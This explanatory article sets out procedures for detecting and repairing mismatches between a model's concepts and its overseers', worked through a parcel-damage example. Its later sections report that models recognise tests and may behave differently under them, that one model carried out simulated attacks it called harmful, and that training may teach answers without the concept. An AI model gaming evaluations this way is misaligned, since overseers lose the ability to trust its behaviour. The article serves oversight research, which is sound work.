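4. Ask a second overseer, who has seen neither answer, and compare the gap between the two people with the gap between people and model.
5. Ask everyone the same question again, and average the answers.
6. If a large gap remains, test the possible causes one at a time. Supply missing facts, reword the question, change one feature of the case, and ask a second question that uses the same concept.

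The procedure uses probabilities because verdicts also depend on aims, as they can for judges deciding on bail.

Asking again shows how much of the gap is random variation. For single answers:

expected squared gap = (difference between the two average answers)² + clerk's variance + model's variance

Suppose the clerk's answers about one parcel have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the model's have a standard deviation of 0.05. Even if their average answers are identical, the expected squared gap is 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.0125, so a typical gap is about 0.11. The company therefore can't infer anything from a gap of 0.1, but random variation is very unlikely to explain a gap of 0.8. Averaging four answers from each would halve the typical gap due to noise.

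The second overseer's predictions provide a baseline for how much people disagree with each other. If one clerk gives "damaged" a probability of 0.10, another gives it 0.15 and the model gives it 0.90, the clerks roughly agree and the model differs from both. If the second clerk gives it 0.85, the clerks differ almost as much from each other as the first does from the model. The company must then settle what its staff mean by "damaged" before it can compare the model with them.

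Now suppose the gap survives these checks for a dented box that contains a vase. The tests might come out like this:

| Question | Clerk | Model | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this parcel damaged? | 0.10 | 0.90 | There is a gap to explain |
| Is it damaged, given an X-ray that shows an intact vase? | 0.02 | 0.85 | Missing information isn't the main cause |
| Are its contents broken? | 0.02 | 0.04 | They agree about the vase |
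| Is the same vase damaged in an undented box? | 0.02 | 0.06 | The model's first answer depended on the dent |
| Would a new box put a crushed parcel of broken plates right? | 0.03 | 0.80 | The model uses "damaged" for the box |

The company should make one change at a time. If it added the X-ray and reworded the question together, and the gap closed, it wouldn't know which change was responsible. It should also try several wordings, because a model's answer can shift with the phrasing alone. Similar results from ten dented boxes would be much better evidence than a result from one vase.

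The question about the new box can show that the clerk and the model have different concepts of damage even when their verdicts match. Both call the crushed parcel damaged, but only the model expects new packaging to solve the problem.

### Why the overseer should answer first

An overseer can save time by reading the model's answer and deciding whether to accept it, but the answer then influences the overseer's own judgment. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made assessments alone and with an AI's recommendation. When they had the recommendation, they gave only slightly more weight to their own first judgment than to the AI's, and time pressure increased the weight they gave the recommendation.

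If the clerk weighted the two equally, seeing the model's 0.9 would move a first judgment of 0.1 to 0.5. The measured gap would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, although neither the clerk's concept of "damaged" nor the model's had changed. The effect may also be hard to undo. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that it isn't easy to usefully help people with their judgments when they can see the output of an AI they know is usually right.

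The breast-screening alerts in Germany followed the safer order, appearing only after the radiologist had read the images. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a more independent arrangement, in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. Their answer stands if they agree. Otherwise, a second person, who also judges without the AI's advice, breaks the tie.

The researchers calculated how this would have worked on ten existing datasets, whose subjects ranged from skin cancer to misleading headlines. The data contained over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The arrangement was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The difference came mainly from the cases where the first person and the AI disagreed:

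| Who settled the disagreement | Correct when the AI was right (21% of all cases) | Correct when the AI was wrong (13% of all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| A second person, without the AI's advice | 71% | 47% |

On these averages, the second person correctly settles about 21 disagreements per 100 cases and the advised person about 18. People who saw the advice mostly kept their first answer, whether or not the AI was right.

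This seems to conflict with the pathology study, where the advice had a strong influence. But advice can move an estimate part of the way towards the AI's without changing a yes-or-no answer. A clerk whose probability rises from 0.10 to 0.45 will still say that the parcel is fine. Recording the probability before showing the advice protects the measurement in both situations.

### What a flag is worth

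Most flags will be false alarms if mismatches are rare. Suppose a model judges 10,000 cases, and in 100 of them it relies on a concept that differs from the overseer's. The difference changes the model's answer in 60 of those cases and leaves it the same in the other 40. The overseer and the model also disagree on 8% of the remaining 9,900 cases for ordinary reasons, such as slips and missing information.

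| | Concept mismatch | No mismatch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 60 | 792 | 852 |
| Agreement | 40 | 9,108 | 9,148 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 60 of the 852 flagged cases involve a mismatch, or about 7%. The calculation is easiest to follow in odds:

odds of mismatch after a flag = odds before × (share of mismatches flagged ÷ share of other cases flagged)

The odds of a mismatch start at 1 to 99. A flag multiplies them by 0.60/0.08, or 7.5, so they become 7.5 to 99. An ordinary cause is still more likely than a mismatch.

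People may overreact to a strange answer. Oktar and colleagues cite research in which people accepted an algorithm's advice until it made an atypical mistake, then quickly lost confidence in it. On these figures, an overseer who took one strange answer as proof that the AI's concept was alien would be wrong 93% of the time.

Steps 4 and 5 can filter out flags that a second overseer or a repeated question explains. Suppose this filter keeps 80% of the true flags and 10% of the rest. That leaves 48 mismatches and about 79 false alarms, so about 38% of the remaining flags mark mismatches. A second filter of the same quality would raise this to 83% if its errors were independent of the first one's, but only 38 of the original 100 mismatches would then remain. In practice, the errors would probably overlap, because a case that confuses one clerk often confuses another.

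The result also depends heavily on how common mismatches are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 cases involved a mismatch and the other rates stayed the same, 45% of unfiltered flags would be on cases with a mismatch. A company should therefore take flags more seriously for a new type of parcel than for one on which the model has passed many varied tests.

### Checking the agreements

No filter can recover the 40 mismatches that produced no disagreement. They are among 9,148 agreements, so an overseer who checked 500 agreements at random would find about two of them on average, and none about 11% of the time.

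The check is still worth doing, because it gives the only estimate of how many mismatches the flags miss. In this example disagreement exposes 60% of the mismatches, a share that corresponds to coverage for pairs of models. If the company finds two silent mismatches in 500 agreements, its best estimate is about 37 silent mismatches in total. But a count of two is so small that the true number could plausibly be from about 4 to 130. A larger sample would narrow that range.

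An overseer may do better to spend some of the time checking the flags that the filter discarded. Twelve of these roughly 725 cases are mismatches, so checking 500 at random would find about eight.

To check an agreement, the checker has to go straight to the tests in step 6, for example by asking whether a new box would fix the problem with the parcel. Rereading the two answers isn't enough, since they are the same. Running these tests on 500 agreements takes far longer than glancing at 500 pairs of answers.

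### Looking for a pattern

Flags are much more informative if they have something in common. Suppose all 60 of the true flags concern dented boxes, but only 2% of the 792 false alarms do. About 76 flags would then concern dented boxes, and 79% of those would involve a mismatch. Sorting the flags by type would work better than the filter in this case, and it wouldn't discard any true flags.

To sort them, the overseer needs to know which types to look for. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction Alignment*, used existing maps of human concepts for this purpose. Such a map links specific concepts to more general ones, such as "schnauzer" to "dog" and "dog" to "animal". For each case, their method adds up the probabilities that a model assigns to specific labels to get a total for each general one. If a model assigns 0.6 to "oak", 0.2 to "maple" and 0.2 to "willow", the total for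 "tree" is 1.0.

The method then measures how much of the model's uncertainty disappears at the more general level:

abstraction match = H(specific labels) − H(general labels), where H = −Σ v log₂ v and v is the probability of each label

Boggust and colleagues show three photographs for which an image classifier split its probability roughly 60/20/20 between three labels. By those numbers, the classifier was equally unsure about each photograph, but the map separates them. The table uses an assumed split of exactly 60/20/20, with the 0.6 on "shark" in the second row.

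| Labels the classifier considered | Uncertainty between labels | Uncertainty between general concepts | Abstraction match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of tree | 1.37 bits | 0 bits | 1.37 bits |
| Shark, whale and dolphin | 1.37 bits | 0.97 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Three things from unrelated groups | 1.37 bits | 1.37 bits | 0 bits |

In the first case, the classifier had recognised a tree but was unsure of the species. In the last, it may have learned to group things in ways people wouldn't, such as putting elephants with mushrooms because both are grey.

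The map separates fish from aquatic mammals, but the classifier was given only tiny photographs in which a shark looks much like a whale. Whether this counts as a mismatch depends on whether the task requires biological categories or visual ones. If visual categories are enough, the overseer should change the map.

The classifier was right 67.7% of the time across the whole test set. It settled on a single label or a single general concept in nearly half of its decisions, but in only 18% of its mistakes. In about half of its mistakes, it spread its probability over at least four unrelated concepts. Most of its errors therefore involved more than confusing closely related labels. It did better with people, where grouping babies, boys, girls, men and women as "people" removed 74% of its uncertainty about them.

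Another of their measures, concept co-confusion, finds pairs of concepts that a model often splits its probability between. It gives a 60/40 split a score of 0.97 and a 90/10 split a score of 0.47, then averages the scores over many cases. When the researchers applied it to language models that had to fill in people's professions, an expert was surprised that the models confused lawyers with painters, but not that they confused journalists with photographers. The experts suspected that the training data was responsible. An overseer could use such pairs to choose test cases before the model and a person have disagreed.

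The method can also expose mismatches between people. Four specialists in medical coding used it to examine the disease codes that staff had assigned to hospital records, and found that staff had used codes for "unspecified" conditions more often than good practice allows. A model trained on those records could learn the same habit, and its predictions would then differ from the official standard because they matched the staff's labels.

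The method relies on a model's uncertainty, so it can't measure alignment when the model is confidently correct, as Boggust and colleagues acknowledge. Confident mistakes cause the same problem. If the delivery company's model gives every dented box a probability of 0.99, there is almost no uncertainty to analyse. The company could still use a map of faults, divided into packaging and contents, to count the disputed parcels under each heading. The evidence that the method is useful to experts is also limited, because it comes from interviews with seven people and doesn't include a comparison with other methods.

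### Repairing the mismatch

Once the company has found that the model judges by the box, it can try to change what the model means by "damaged". *Alignment Games* describes such a repair as a cycle. One party notices evidence of a difference, makes a "move" to diagnose or reduce it, observes how the other responds, and checks whether the remaining difference still matters. The paper lists dozens of moves, including these:

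| Move | How the company might use it |
|---|---|
| Specify the context | Explain that the verdict decides whether a customer gets a refund |
| Give a counterexample | Show a dented box with an intact vase and label it undamaged |
| Probe a value | Ask which of two chipped cups counts as damaged |
| Pose a counterfactual | Ask whether the parcel would still be damaged in a new box |
| Set a constraint | Rule that a dent alone never makes a parcel damaged |

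The best response depends on how precisely the client has identified the problem. In the paper's main example, a client asks an AI to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The client wants bold shapes and less text, but the AI adds bright colours and cartoons. Asking it to make the poster "less childish" might tone down the colours but leave just as much text. If the client only senses that something is wrong, comparing two alternatives is more useful than correcting the AI immediately. A direct instruction works better once the client knows there is too much text.

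A repair can also disturb things that were already satisfactory, which the paper calls "collateral change". Suppose the company tells the model to ignore dents but still gives it only photographs of the outside. The model then has no evidence of breakage and passes every parcel. It now agrees with the clerk about the 15 parcels in every 1,000 that have only a dent, but it misses the 50 with both faults and still misses the 5 with only broken contents. Agreement falls from 980 parcels to 945. Correcting the word alone would make the model less useful, because the model also needs X-rays to apply the clerk's concept.

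The company should therefore check the repair on new parcels of every kind, including those on which the model and the clerk already agreed. It can ignore differences that never affect the task. Either the model's concept or the human one may need to change. For example, if customers who send gifts complain about dented boxes, the company might adopt part of the model's concept.

The paper offers no experimental evidence that these moves work. Its examples reinterpret problems that other researchers reported with three existing systems, and the suggested diagnosis may be wrong. The company therefore has to judge a repair by the model's answers to new cases.

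### When the overseer knows less than the model

The second overseer in step 4 can show that a view is common among people, but not that it is correct. In the averages that Berger and colleagues report, two people agreed with each other against a correct AI in about 6 cases out of 100 (29% of 21), and against a mistaken AI in about 6 (47% of 13). So when two people contradicted the AI, the AI was right about half the time. Cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, and a second person can repeat the first one's mistake.

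The quality of the overseer's own concept matters less for finding a mismatch than for deciding who is right. The two clerks can discover that the model uses "damaged" differently even if their own concept is the worse one. Some tests also work when the overseer doesn't know the answer. A clerk who can't read an X-ray still knows that moving the address label shouldn't change whether the item is damaged. If moving the label changes the model's answer, something is wrong with the model's rule, whichever answer was correct.

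People have to understand a feature before they can vary it, so they would not think to test a model's response to, for example, a property of glass that only the model had discovered. The overseer could instead look for groups of disputed cases where the model's predictions later prove correct, and then examine what those cases have in common. This requires reliable information about outcomes and enough time to wait for it.

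Second opinions also require extra work from people. In the ten datasets, the first person and the AI disagreed, and so needed a tie-breaker, in 22% to 49% of cases. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving the most skilled people as tie-breakers, since only a minority of cases reach them. In five of the datasets, pairing the least accurate third of people with a tie-breaker from the most accurate third improved on AI advice by 17 percentage points. Using a tie-breaker from the least accurate third generally did slightly worse than AI advice. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews on their own were right only 51.1% of the time, so a second person's judgment was little better than a guess.

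In the example with 10,000 cases, the full procedure would need 10,000 first judgments, 852 second opinions and about 127 detailed investigations. The first judgments would take most of the time. A company that can't have people judge every case could have them judge a random sample and use a second model to screen the rest, but it would then miss mistakes that both models make.

### When the model suspects a test

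Some of the questions in step 6 look like tests, and a model that notices this may not answer as it would in ordinary work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines new models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. In 96% of runs of one of the tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings by 凤凰网科技.

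A model can consider this possibility and still answer as usual, so a more relevant figure comes from Anthropic's own audits of the same model, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Reviewers who examined the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

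If a model answers more like its overseer when it suspects it is being tested, tests will hide differences that exist in ordinary work. If suspicion makes it more cautious instead, tests will produce disagreements that wouldn't occur in ordinary work.

The company can reduce the problem by taking its test cases from ordinary deliveries and mixing them with the day's parcels. Staff could move a vase from a dented box to an undamaged one and send it through the usual cameras, producing a more natural image than an edited photograph. The company could also submit the same parcel twice, once as ordinary work and once as an announced test. If the model's answers normally vary by 0.05 but differ by 0.30 between the two settings, the announced tests are a poor guide to its everyday behaviour. This check would fail if the model also recognised the disguised test.

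The company should also compare the model's answers with its actions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Claude Mythos 5 often carried out attacks in simulations even when, asked directly, it said they would harm real people. A model could likewise give the clerk's definition of "damaged" in an interview and still pay refunds for dents.

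### When training removes the evidence

Training the model on the flagged cases until the disagreements stop could teach it the overseer's concept, or only which answers the overseer gives in such cases. Oktar and colleagues' warning about models that can no longer express disagreement applies especially here, because the company would be removing the disagreements that revealed the mismatch.

An overseer can't distinguish these outcomes by counting flags, but can do so with the random check of agreements. Suppose training reduces the visible mismatches in the earlier example from 60 to 6. If the model has largely learned the overseer's concept, the silent mismatches should become rarer too. If it has only learned what to answer, the mismatches that used to be visible will now be silent.

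| | Visible mismatches | Silent mismatches | Expected in a random check of 500 agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 2.2 |
| After training, if the model has mostly learned the concept | 6 | 4 | 0.2 |
| After training, if the model has learned only the answers | 6 | 94 | 5.1 |

With such small counts, the company would need to check several thousand agreements, or repeat the check over several months, to be confident of the difference. It should also keep some types of disputed case out of training. If the model stops flagging dented boxes but still predicts that a new box will repair broken plates, it has probably learned a list of exceptions.

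Where possible, the company should train the model on what was inside the boxes instead of on the clerk's verdicts, so that training doesn't reward the model for copying the clerk's mistakes. The random check also requires someone to open the boxes, because a human simulator would pass any check based on the photographs that the clerk used.
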